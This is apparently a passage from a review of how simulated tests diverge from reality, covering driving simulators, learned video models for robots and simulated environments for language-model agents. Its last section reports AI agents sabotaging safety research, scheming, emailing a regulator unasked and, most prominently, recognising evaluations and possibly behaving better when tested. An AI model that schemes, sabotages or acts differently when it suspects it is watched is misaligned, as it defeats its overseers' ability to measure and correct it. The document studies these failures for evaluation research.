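The study compared three ways of searching for failures. One used a single simulator. Another, from an earlier paper, ran separate searches in two simulators and then exchanged the results. The study's own method, MultiSim, tried every road in two simulators during the search and favoured roads on which the car did badly in both. On average, 47 percent of the failures found with a single simulator were valid, so by this definition about 53 percent depended on the simulator. The exchange method's failures were valid 65 percent of the time, and MultiSim's 70 percent.

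Part of the difference between the methods comes from how failures were checked. A failure from a single-simulator search had to recur in ten reruns, five in each of the other two simulators, while a failure from a two-simulator search had to recur in only five. If the car left the lane on some road 95 percent of the time in every simulator, the failure would have a 77 percent chance of recurring in all five reruns and a 60 percent chance of recurring in all ten.

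Results for individual systems also varied widely around the averages. With BeamNG and Donkey together, 99 percent of the failures found for DAVE-2 were valid, but only about a quarter of those found for TCP were. With BeamNG and Udacity, the figure for TCP rose to 80 percent. No pair of simulators was best for every system, and a team has no obvious way to know in advance which pair suits its own.

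MultiSim mainly reduces wasted effort. Single simulators generally reported more failures in total. For DAVE-2, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair of simulators did, but also many more that did not carry over.

Some of the mismatches have simple explanations. The car in Udacity could not steer as sharply as the cars in the other two simulators. In BeamNG, the car often drifted into the left lane just before the end of the road, perhaps because BeamNG draws it differently.

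### Predicting where simulators will differ

Running every road in two simulators takes a lot of computing time, so the researchers also trained a classifier to predict from a road's shape whether the verdicts from BeamNG and Donkey would differ. When compared on one road where the verdicts differed and one where they matched, the classifier assigned the higher chance of a difference to the correct road 81 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the system. MultiSim could then skip any road for which the predicted chance was above 70 percent.

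This helped most for TCP, where the pair of simulators had worked badly. The average number of valid failures per search rose from 4.1 to 8.3. For the other two systems it barely changed, from 23.0 to 25.3 and from 15.5 to 15.8, although the results varied less between searches. The first valid failure came somewhat earlier for DAVE-2, at about the same point for TCP, and later for ViT. The classifier also took extra work to train, because its examples came from ten earlier searches, five of which the researchers ran specially to find roads where the verdicts differed.

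For DAVE-2, most of the roads the classifier picked out lay between those on which the car clearly failed and those on which it clearly passed. The missed failure in Fremont's trial also came from a case with failures nearby. Both results suggest that verdicts are least reliable near the boundary between passing and failing. Skipping those roads makes the search more efficient but leaves out the tests whose real outcome is most uncertain.

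### Why agreement is not enough

Sorokin and colleagues did not drive a physical car, so they call a failure "valid" when three simulators agree on it. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that agreement among simulators does not establish agreement with physical outcomes. The exchange method has somewhat better support, since its inventors found that two simulators together predicted failures better than either did alone. But those failures occurred in a digital twin of a small car, which is another simulator.

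Different simulators can give matching results because they leave out the same conditions. All three in this study showed an asphalt road through green grass in sunny weather. If a network can't detect lane markings in heavy rain, tests in all three will still show it driving safely. Udacity and Donkey may also share errors because both use the Unity game engine.

A failure that appears in only one simulator may still be real. BeamNG models the car's body in more detail than the other two, so it might be the only one to show a failure that depends on how the body flexes. Even a failure caused by Udacity's weak steering could be real if some real cars steer poorly.

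Suppose a team uses three simulators whose errors are independent, and each one shows 80 percent of real failures and falsely shows a failure in 5 percent of harmless tests. The team has to decide how many simulators must show a failure before it takes the failure seriously.

| Rule | Real failures kept | Harmless tests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one simulator shows a failure | 99.2% | 14.3% |
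| All three show a failure | 51.2% | 0.0125% |

Requiring all three to agree removes nearly every false alarm but discards almost half of the real failures. That may be acceptable for a team with a few days of track time that wants failures it can reproduce. It would be a bad rule for deciding whether to release a car, because the discarded failures would count as passes.

It is also optimistic to assume that the simulators err independently. If a flaw common to all three produces a failure in 1 percent of harmless tests, flagging only the failures that all three show will still flag at least 1 percent of harmless tests, 80 times the figure in the table. If all three leave out whatever causes a tenth of the real failures, no rule for combining their results can find more than 90 percent of the real failures.

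### What 235 studies measured

Few published studies report paired verdicts like those from the track and the model car. Lambertenghi and colleagues found 235 peer-reviewed studies since 2018 that measure or try to reduce the reality gap in driving tests. Only 8 of them, including the one by Stocco and colleagues, report how often the system passed or failed, or how often a human had to take over. By comparison, 107 compare sensor data or perception, and 96 compare the driving system's behaviour, such as its speed and path.

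Only 61 of the studies report measurements from more than one of four categories: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Nine cover at least three categories, and three cover all four. Measuring several categories does not by itself show which discrepancies change test verdicts. For example, a study can report that its simulated images look slightly wrong and that its simulated car crashes too often without showing that the images caused the crashes.

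To find out which discrepancies change a test's verdict, researchers would have to vary them one at a time. Most of the studies so far, 179 of the 235, instead propose ways to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. A method can make simulated images more realistic and still leave errors large enough to reverse a verdict.

Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of paired simulated and physical runs that report all four combinations of pass and fail and separate routine tests from those near the limit. Outsiders can seldom compile these results from existing work, because 188 of the 235 studies released no code, data or other test material. The mapping also leaves out companies' unpublished measurements.

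## Experiments on learned world models used to judge robots

People built the simulators in those trials by hand, but many robot developers now test policies in learned video models. A robot arm at a table can repeat a task hundreds of times without endangering anyone, so researchers have compared far more attempts than a test track allows. Agreement between the video models and the real robots ranges from nearly perfect to none.

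### How a policy runs inside a video model

A test starts with one camera image and an instruction such as "put the banana in the box". The policy chooses a few movements, the world model generates the images that follow, and the cycle repeats, as in the Gemini Robotics Team's tests with Veo. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop for a model called Prophet, which also keeps a buffer of recent images to keep the scene consistent between clips.

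When the run ends, a judge decides from the video whether the robot succeeded. In WorldGym, a policy gets up to 40 steps, according to *World-Gymnast* (2026). A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then gives five separate verdicts, and the majority decides. If each verdict had an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. But if the gripper hides the object and all five verdicts rest on the same wrong guess, voting doesn't correct the error.

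Researchers then repeat this for several policies and compare the results with reference runs, which take place on a physical robot or in a conventional simulator. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) gives the usual measure of agreement as a formula:

ρ = Corr(S_real(π), S_wm(π))

Here S_real(π) is the success rate of policy π in the real runs, and S_wm(π) is its success rate in the world model. If ρ is 1, plotting one success rate against the other for each policy gives points on a rising straight line.

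Some studies record the robot's movements during a reference run and give the world model the whole recording, so the policy never has to react to a generated image.

### Where the errors come in

A world model may not follow the robot's movements closely enough. It learns from recordings in which a person or an earlier policy chose the movements, and a new policy may choose movements that those recordings hardly cover. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this the action-coverage gap.

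The recordings can also be inaccurate. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, show their model where the arm should go by drawing the commanded pose in the camera image, which works badly if the recorded camera position is slightly off. An error of a few pixels can change whether a gripper closes around a mug's handle or beside it. When they corrected the camera positions, the average error in the position of the robot's hand fell from 7.7 to 4.6 pixels on one dataset and from 11.8 to 8.1 on another.

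Even if the arm moves correctly, the model has to predict what happens to the object. Most recordings show successful demonstrations, with few missed grasps or dropped objects, so a model can learn that objects rise whenever a gripper closes and lifts. Li and colleagues describe videos in which an object rises with a gripper that missed it, an error that would hide a real failure in a safety check. Models can also make an object vanish or duplicate it, which could make a good attempt look like a failure. In their survey of robot manipulation, Wang and colleagues warn that a video can look plausible and still get contact between objects wrong.

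Errors also build up because each clip starts from the end of the last one. The widely used model Ctrl-World typically generates one second of video at a time, so a 40-second task takes 40 clips. If the model had a 2 percent chance of losing track of an object in each clip, it would do so at least once in 55 percent of runs.

Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, name long runs and unfamiliar scenes as two of the main weaknesses of current video models. They retrained the part of a model that compresses images to make each compressed image easier to predict from the one before. This reduced image errors in both conditions by 15 to 24 percent and raised the correlation with real success rates by up to 0.45. The way a model compresses images can therefore greatly change the results of a robot test, though few people testing a robot would think to ask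 about it.

### Studies that found close agreement

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the closest match with real robots, using a model called HF-WM. Its developers compared the model's predictions with real results in 90 sessions for each of six general-purpose policies. HF-WM generated videos from the first image and the policy's movements, and GPT-5 judged them. Across the six policies, the predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983.

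*WorldEval* (2025) also trained a video model on 1,400 recordings of real robots and found a strong correlation between performance in the model and in over 1,000 real trials. Oefinger and colleagues cite WorldGym as evidence that a learned model can rank policies in the same order as real trials.

These results need some care because HF-WM worked from a finished list of movements, which can contain clues about the outcome. If a robot misses a cup and reaches for it again, the second reach suggests that the first one failed. Such clues aren't available to a model that runs in a loop with the policy.

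Results also depend on which policies are compared. *RoboScape* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.953 with a conventional simulator, but all the policies were versions of one policy, saved at different points in its training. Telling a half-trained policy from a finished one is easier than telling two good ones apart. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the model.

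A world model's success rates can also correlate highly with real ones and still have a large bias. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two world models with a real robot on three tasks, such as putting a banana in a box. Both models made the tasks easier than they were in reality, although the better one tracked the differences between policies more closely. If three policies really succeed 30, 50 and 70 percent of the time and a model shows 50, 70 and 90 percent, the correlation is exactly 1, but the model has hidden at least 20 failures in every 100 attempts.

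### Comparing how robots fail as well as how often

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested whether learned models also reproduce the way policies fail. They used seven models and three sets of reference runs:

- RoboTwin, a simulator of a two-armed robot, with 20 tasks and five policies.
- LIBERO, a simulator of a single arm, with ten tasks and three policies.
- A physical G1 humanoid robot that swept up trash and collected clothes, with four versions of a policy for each task.

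Each policy attempted each task 50 times. The researchers trained the world models further on expert demonstrations for each platform, then ran the policies inside them in a closed loop from the same starting images. One model, BWM, was used only on RoboTwin. Two AI judges reviewed the videos and agreed on 90.1 percent of them, and a human expert settled the rest. Generated runs could last 20 percent longer than the reference runs. In a sample of 3,500 RoboTwin failures that reached this limit, only 17 succeeded when given more time, so the time limit explains very few of the failures.

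Results vary between runs even in a perfect model, so the researchers repeated the reference runs in both simulators and scored the second set against the first as a baseline. These are the results for RoboTwin:

| | Simulator repeated | Seven learned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.942 | −0.307 to 0.597 |
| Average error in the frequency of each type of failure | 6.1 points | 15.9 to 33.5 points |
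| Correlation of failures at each stage of a task | 0.903 | −0.123 to 0.095 |
| Total error in failure frequencies across all stages | 9.4 points | 63.3 to 81.7 points |

The correlations compare five policies within each task and are then averaged over the 20 tasks. If a model's success rates were unrelated to the reference, its average would usually fall within about 0.2 of zero, as it did for four of the seven models. The best model, DW05, clearly did better than chance, but it had two advantages. Its developers had already released a version adapted to RoboTwin, and each run began with a short stretch of movements from the reference run. BWM also received these movements but scored only 0.039.

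The benchmark divides failures into two types. In a planning failure, the robot chooses the wrong object or does things in the wrong order. In an execution failure, it attempts the right thing but does it badly, for example by dropping a cloth. In one comparison, the reference robot dropped the cloth, while the robot in the generated video tried to grasp the basket. Both runs count as failures, but a developer who relied on the generated video would work on the robot's choice of target instead of its grip.

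### Right success rate, wrong failures

One of the RoboTwin tasks is to arrange three blocks by size. A policy called FastWAM failed at an identifiable stage in 88 percent of the simulator's runs and in 90 percent of those generated by a model called A2World. Comparing only these totals would miss A2World's errors about where the policy fails. In the simulator, 66 percent of runs failed when the robot tried to grasp the small block, and 16 percent failed when it placed a block. In A2World's runs, those figures were 20 percent and 44 percent.

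A model can rank policies correctly despite mistakes like these, because the ranking depends only on each policy's overall failure rate. Suppose three policies fail 20, 40 and 60 percent of the time, always when grasping. A model that predicts the same rates but puts every failure at the placing stage will still rank them correctly. This may happen often, since a clumsy policy probably fails often even in a poor model.

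This also shows a weakness in the usual table of real, spurious and missed failures. If the real robot fails to grasp a block and the generated robot grasps it but drops it later, both runs end in failure, so the result is recorded as a real failure found. A team that checks only the final outcome won't notice that the generated run omitted the failed grasp and added a drop that didn't happen.

For the physical G1 robot, the average error in the frequency of each failure type was 9.2 to 23.6 points, depending on the model. The total error across stages was 34 to 83 points. The researchers didn't repeat the real runs to measure ordinary variation, which may account for some of this error. A2World reproduced differences between the policy versions moderately well for sweeping, with a correlation of 0.51 for failure types, but for clothes the correlation was −0.21. With only four versions of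 each policy, correlations of this size can easily arise by chance.

### The bottle that turned 20 degrees

Safety testers often want to know when a robot that normally works will fail. The WorldFailBench team therefore selected 60 pairs of similar scenes in each simulator that differed only in an object's position, angle or size. They chose pairs in which the policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points over ten runs of each scene. They then measured the difference again with ten fresh runs, so that chance in the first runs wouldn't exaggerate it.

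In one RoboTwin pair, the policy LingBot-VLA-v2 has to handle a bottle. In the simulator, it succeeds every time when the bottle is turned 60 degrees from its original angle, and fails every time when the bottle is turned another 20 degrees in the same direction. With the same extra turn, the policy's success rate rose in four of the seven learned models and stayed the same in one. It fell only in A2World and GE-Sim 2.0, by 20 percentage points in each instead of 100.

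Even the two models that showed a decline may have done so by chance. Each model ran the policy ten times per scene, so a 20-point decline is a difference of two runs. A model that gave the policy a 50 percent chance of success at both angles would show a decline at least that large about a quarter of the time. The four models that showed an increase must each have generated at least one success at the second angle, where the simulator had none.

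Across all 60 RoboTwin pairs, the best models identified the harder scene in 68.5 percent of cases for position, 59 percent for angle and 75.8 percent for size. Repeated simulator runs identified it in 95 to 100 percent of cases. In 400 of 420 comparisons (seven models on 60 pairs each), the model underestimated how much the change affected success.

The 95 percent figure is weaker evidence that learned models hide failures than it seems, because it partly reflects how the researchers chose the pairs. Every pair had shown a large change in the simulator. When success in the simulator falls from 100 percent to 0, a model can only match that change or understate it, so even random guesses would usually count as understatements. The set also contains no pairs chosen because success stayed the same, so it can't be used to measure how often a model wrongly predicts a decline. The 420 comparisons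 aren't independent either, because all seven models were tested on the same pairs.

These tests also compare the learned models with a conventional simulator, not with reality. A real robot might lose the bottle at a different angle, or not at all. The tests do show that the learned models couldn't reproduce a fairly simple artificial world after training on demonstrations from it.

On LIBERO, the models made the opposite mistake and showed policies failing where they succeeded in the simulator. Turning a book from 40 to 50 degrees reduced a policy's success in the simulator from 100 to 70 percent, but three of the six models showed 0 percent at both angles. In another LIBERO task, the robot has to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket. The three policies failed to grasp the soup in 18 to 36 percent of simulator runs but in 98 to 100 percent of runs generated by one model, DreamDojo, which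 would have turned nearly all of their successes into false failures.

### Invented grasps, counted one by one

Success rates and frequencies can hide errors that cancel out. *DreamTrue* reports the verdict for each attempt, so readers can count both false failures and missed real ones. Li and colleagues ran 240 attempts with four policies on three RoboTwin tasks, and 144 of them failed in the simulator. They gave the recorded movements to Ctrl-World and to their own model. People who didn't know which model had made each video then judged the outcome.

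| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Missed failures, out of 144 failures | 26 (18%) | 12 (8%) |
| Spurious failures, out of 96 successes | 13 (14%) | 11 (11%) |
| Average error in success rates | 12.92 points | 7.08 points |
| Average success rate compared with the simulator | 5.42 points too high | 0.42 points too high |

Compared with the simulator, Ctrl-World overestimated success rates most for policies that rarely succeeded. Li and colleagues attribute this to videos in which failed grasps turn into completed ones. DreamTrue halved the number of missed failures but barely changed the number of false failures. Its average success rate is almost exactly right only because 12 errors in one direction nearly cancel 11 in the other.

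Li and colleagues did this without recording any new failures. They took recorded movements and changed where the robot's hand ended up, so that some grasps would miss, and had the video model generate the results. No real video of these altered movements exists, but people can still see that an object shouldn't rise after the gripper misses it. The researchers trained another AI model on videos that people had marked for such defects, then used its scores to correct the video model. On 160 test cases with altered movements, the share of videos with a physically implausible interaction fell from 48 to 6 percent.

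A world model can generate video with no visible defects and still predict the wrong outcome. When a gripper closes near the edge of a cup, a successful grasp and a near miss can both look plausible. GE-Sim 2.0 had implausible interactions in only 7.5 percent of its videos in the same test, but in WorldFailBench its success rates correlated at just 0.26 with the simulator's. The two studies used different robots and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

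Ctrl-World's results differ even more between the studies. Its correlation with RoboTwin was 0.860 in *DreamTrue* and 0.173 in WorldFailBench. In *DreamTrue*, the model worked from recorded movements, so its errors couldn't change what a policy did next. Li and colleagues also calculated one correlation across all tasks and policies together. If some tasks are easy for every policy and others are hard, a model can score well by predicting which tasks are easy, even if it can't tell which policies are better. WorldFailBench removes this advantage by comparing policies within each task. The studies also used different policies and trained the models differently, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributed to the gap in correlation.

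Even DreamTrue's error rates would be a problem for a robot that rarely fails. At those rates, the earlier campaign, with 10 real failures in 10,000 scenarios, would yield about 1,145 false failures and about 9 real ones.

### Accrediting a model before counting its verdicts

Oefinger and colleagues propose requiring developers to accredit a learned model before anyone treats its results as safety evidence. Engineers normally test an unchecked policy in a simulator they have already checked, but a learned model may be unchecked too. The proposal adapts existing standards for conventional simulators, which require a simulator to be accurate enough for a stated use rather than as realistic as possible. It has five levels, which a model must meet in order.

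| Level | What the developer has to show | What the model's verdicts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video is realistic and stable | Nothing yet |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different videos | Still nothing, since the videos may not match reality |
| L2 | The model has stated limits on conditions and length of run, and it detects and refuses cases outside them | Valid only inside those limits |
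| L3 | Engineers can tell failures caused by the model from failures caused by the policy | No verdicts count outside the limits, but failures there are traceable |
| L4 | Results in the model correlate with real results inside the limits | Count as safety evidence |

The researchers tried the lower levels on two driving models, Vista and Epona. The model that generated better-looking video followed the car's actions less well. With only two models, this reversal would happen half the time even if the two qualities were unrelated. The result shows that good-looking video doesn't guarantee accurate responses to the car's actions, but it doesn't show that improving one harms the other.

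*DreamTrue* further supports treating realism as only a minimum requirement. The model scored 72.84 on a combined measure of video quality before it was corrected for implausible grasps and 72.51 afterwards, although the correction cut the share of videos with implausible interactions by seven-eighths. A developer choosing by video quality would therefore have picked the uncorrected version. That version also followed the commanded arm movements almost as accurately as the corrected one, so testing whether the video follows the robot's actions might not have exposed the problem either.

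Oefinger and colleagues describe conventional simulators as trusted by construction, which probably gives the simulators too much credit. In the driving study by Sorokin and colleagues, fewer than half of the failures found in one simulator recurred in two others. Researchers can measure a learned model's reality gap for a robot at a table by running the same attempt on the real robot, as the WorldFailBench team did. Oefinger and colleagues call the gap "immeasurable" because no recording exists of the futures the model generates, which is true for an event such as a tornado that nobody filmed.

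A rival proposal, *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), has eight levels and treats their order as a simplification. It points out that a model that predicts a compressed description of the scene might produce poor video but still help a robot make good decisions. That conflicts with Oefinger and colleagues' use of video quality as the first requirement, though they limit their proposal to models that generate video. If developers want to train policies in the model, the rival proposal also calls for extra tests of whether a policy can exploit the model's errors.

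The middle levels are currently hard to meet. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general method for stating a model's limits and reliably detecting cases outside them, and that real failure data for L3 is scarce.

L4 has a different problem. It requires only a correlation, so a model that makes every task 20 points easier could pass, and so could one that puts every failure at the wrong stage. A better test would require counts of missed and spurious failures in paired runs, including runs near the point where the policy starts to fail.

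### Which error is more common

Missed failures seem somewhat more common than false ones in these experiments, but the evidence is mixed. Ctrl-World missed 26 failures and produced 13 false ones, though there were also more real failures than successes to get wrong. It missed 18 percent of the real failures and showed 14 percent of the real successes as failures, a difference that could be due to chance. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* made tasks easier than they were for a physical robot, but the researchers made only five real attempts per policy and task. The RoboTwin scene changes also suggest more missed failures, though the researchers had selected large changes.

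LIBERO is the clearest exception, and its errors were larger than those in any other study. For the G1 robot, the published errors in failure types and stages give the size of each difference but not its direction, so they don't show which kind of error was more common.

One possible explanation is that models trained mostly on successes tend to show a grasp succeeding when they only have to generate video of recorded movements. In a closed loop, where the policy responds to the model's images, a blurred or distorted image can also make a competent policy reach for the wrong place, which creates a false failure. But the tests in *Persistent Robot World Models* also ran the policies inside the model, and the tasks were still too easy. Testing the same models on the same attempts, both with recorded movements and in a closed loop, would help settle this.

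The pessimism seen on LIBERO is easy to discover. If a model shows a policy failing every time, one successful attempt on the real robot proves the model wrong. A missed failure can take much longer to find. If a real robot drops something in 1 percent of attempts and the model never shows this, a team needs about 300 real attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a drop.

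## Simulated environments for testing language-model agents

A language-model agent works mostly in text. It reads a request and calls tools, which are programs that send an email, run a command or look up an order. Its test world may be a simulated office with invented emails, a mock computer network, or a second language model that simulates the tools and the people. Like the learned video models used for robots, these worlds create false failures and hide real ones. An added difficulty is that the agent may notice that it is being tested and behave differently.

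### How testers build and score a simulated office

One way to build such a world is to write the tools as ordinary code. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) starts from a list of the tools a scenario needs, including tools for looking around, taking safe actions and taking risky ones. The tools keep an invented state in memory and update it when the agent acts, but they never contact a real service, so an agent that deletes the customer database changes only data in the tester's program.

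The other way is to let a language model improvise the environment. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, gives an "auditor" model a short description of what to test for. The auditor writes the agent's standing instructions, defines its tools, sends it messages as the user, and makes up the result whenever the agent calls a tool. Another model then reads the transcript and scores it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute built on Petri in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). They placed four models as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, where the models had chances to sabotage safety research.

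The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try another approach, for example after a refusal, so one test can have several branches. Souly and colleagues report results for the last branch, for any branch and for the average branch, and the choice can greatly change the measured rate of misbehavior. If an agent had an independent 5 percent chance of misbehaving in each branch, it would misbehave in at least one of eight branches 34 percent of the time.

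The choice of benchmark also matters, because a model that ranks as the safest on one may rank poorly on another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.10, which is no better than chance. The benchmarks cover different risks, so the disagreement doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

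### Failures that exist only in the emulation

In 2023, Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, in which a language model emulates the tools. It has 144 test cases, which use 36 sets of tools and cover nine types of risk. In each case, the user's request is harmless but leaves out something important, such as which files the agent must not delete. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which reuses the test, reports that the emulator is given what each request leaves out and which actions would be risky, and uses this information to make the situation harder.

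Even the safest agent tested in ToolEmu failed 23.9 percent of the time, according to Li and colleagues' survey. Human reviewers judged 68.8 percent of the failures ToolEmu identified to be real risks, so about three in ten were spurious. In the earlier driving campaign, only 14 percent of reported failures were real, but only one scenario in a thousand actually failed. ToolEmu is designed to make failures common, which raises the share of reported failures that are real. It also means that the 23.9 percent figure doesn't estimate how often an agent fails in ordinary use.

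A failure can be spurious because an emulated tool did something the real one wouldn't, or because the grader misread a harmless run. Later studies have looked at both problems.

*MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 recorded interactions with the real tools, including 25 that had failed. The researchers first restored the state each real tool had been in, so that the simulator wouldn't be penalized for a missing user ID. A simpler simulator returned generic error messages where the real server gave specific codes. The researchers' own simulator scored roughly three times as high on two measures of how closely its wording matched the real responses. Details like error codes can change what an agent does next. If a simulated payment tool reports only "error", an agent may pay again, even though the real server would have reported that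 the first payment went through.

OpenAI has tested simulated tools on a much larger scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with a coding agent. They replayed the sessions with a newer model while another model supplied the tool results. A judge then compared the real and simulated endings and had to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly chose the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original session, a working copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge chose wrongly 49.5 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

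The result is impressive, but much of the improved "simulation" is real code and real records. The original session also helps less when the new model acts quite differently from the old one, as is likely when it fails in a new way.

Graders can be a bigger problem than tools. Souly and colleagues used a language model to flag possible sabotage, then had people check a sample of the flagged runs. Every run they checked was a false alarm, and the team confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models.

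### Simulated customers are too polite

Many tests also need a user, and language models tend to play very agreeable ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. They then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks, with the same customer-service agent.

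The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. It failed about 36 times per 100 with people and 22 with the easiest simulator, so testing with that simulator hid roughly four in ten failures. Real customers wrote short messages in 29 percent of their turns and were polite in 15 percent. When GPT-4o simulated the customer, it wrote short messages in 1 percent of turns and was polite in 49 percent. Simulated customers also tended to give their details at the start, so the agent rarely had to work out what was missing.

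Zhou and colleagues combined these differences into a realism index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when they measured groups of people against one another. In a small trial with 50 tasks, they told one model how real customers behave, and its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 because some habits became more human and others less. Four models trained specially to imitate users or human conversation erred in the other direction, and the agent did worse with them than with people. The researchers think this happened because these models were bad at following the instructions for their role.

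The benchmark's automatic score, which checks whether the final state of the database matches the expected one, also had errors. Real customers considered 70.6 percent of the interactions scored as failures to be successful, and 33 percent of those scored as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers can also misjudge an interaction, since they may be happy to get a refund that the rules forbid.

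*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model that plays the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated customers made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers represented speakers of Indian English and African American English least accurately, so a test could easily miss failures that mainly affect those customers.

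### The objection that the scenarios are contrived

A test can have realistic tools and still put the agent in a situation it would never encounter in real use. Suppose an agent finds documents proving fraud at its fictional employer, is bluntly ordered to drop the matter, and has no human it can consult. If it then emails a regulator, the tester records a drastic action that nobody asked for. A critic can reply that the test gave the agent few other options.

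Good evidence supports this objection. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that situations like this one produced much of the misconduct by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in ordinary Petri tests. In more realistic tests, the combination never came up, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns with the people it was working for. The paper also cites tests of Google's Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell close to zero with more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave. Li and colleagues describe a study of scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own goals. Removing a single tool cut the scheming rate from 59 to 3 percent.

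Sometimes the auditor distorts a scenario without anyone intending it. Souly and colleagues wanted an ordinary task about improving a model's mathematics. Their auditor, which had been told to look for misconduct, changed the task to teaching models to do pupils' homework for them, and the models being tested sometimes refused.

Testers reply that ordinary situations can't reveal rare, severe failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) accepts that hand-picked prompts may be a poor guide to how often a behaviour occurs in general use, and replays ordinary conversations instead. But this method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so OpenAI keeps the stress tests as well. Souly and colleagues add that many of the risks they study arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet, so there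 are no ordinary conversations to replay.

I think the two sides are mostly talking about different quantities:

Live failure rate = how often the situation arises × how often the agent fails in it

A contrived test estimates only how often an agent fails once a situation arises, not how often the situation arises. For an agent that handles 10 million tasks a day, a one-in-10-million situation arises about once a day. If the agent fails in 59 percent of such situations, it will fail this way about four times a week, and if it fails in 3 percent, about once a month. So a strange scenario can be worth testing, but its result isn't a forecast until someone estimates how often the situation arises. The result may also depend heavily on details such as which tools are available.

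### When the agent recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a system recognises that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than it would in real use, the test misses failures.

Researchers can count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested. In the UK institute's scenarios, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7 percent of cases without a reasoning step and 17.1 percent with one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 percent. These figures probably underestimate awareness, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Researchers can also show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test. The resulting detection rate is closer to an upper limit, because a model may recognize a test when asked but never consider the question while working.

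Williams and colleagues used both kinds of measure on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In the table, "simulated deployment" means replaying real conversations with a new reply from the model, and the last column counts any of the model's reasoning about how someone is overseeing or scoring it.

| | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
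| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

GPT-5.2 could identify the traditional tests almost perfectly, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. This doesn't prove that recognizing a test made it behave better, but a monitor judged that thoughts about testing or oversight influenced its decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the simulated deployment.

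Souly and colleagues distinguish two things that can reveal to a model that it is being tested: the environment, such as a suspiciously convenient tool or an unnatural user, and the task itself. They rebuilt the instructions and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran everyday tasks in their copy. When models were asked to distinguish these runs from the institute's real use of Claude Code, even the best was right only 62 percent of the time. But the models still recognized sabotage scenarios as tests when these ran in the same copy.

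Adding realistic materials to a test does little to make it convincing when the task itself is suspicious. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real instructions and tool definitions for a scenario in which an agent could prevent its own shutdown. With the original scenario, a judge comparing tests with real conversations almost never mistook the test for the real one. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the rate of this mistake to 15.0 percent of comparisons, and adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3 percent.

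A model's suspicion that a task is fake distorts a test less if the model is equally suspicious in real use. Kissane and colleagues found some sign of this. When they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations with one another, it tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as the fakes. If harmful-looking requests make a model cautious for the same reason in tests and in real use, the test result still applies. It stops applying if real use contains evidence that settles the model's doubt, such as months of consistent emails.

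### Why one visible flaw can spoil thousands of runs

Grass that is the wrong shade of green in a driving simulator may not affect the result at all, because the car doesn't drive more carefully when it sees fake grass. A language model, however, might behave more carefully when it notices something fake. A made-up company name or an email with an impossible date has nothing to do with whether the agent would leak a password, but it can reveal the test, and the agent may then behave well throughout. The tester therefore has to worry about every visible detail, even those unrelated to the hazard.

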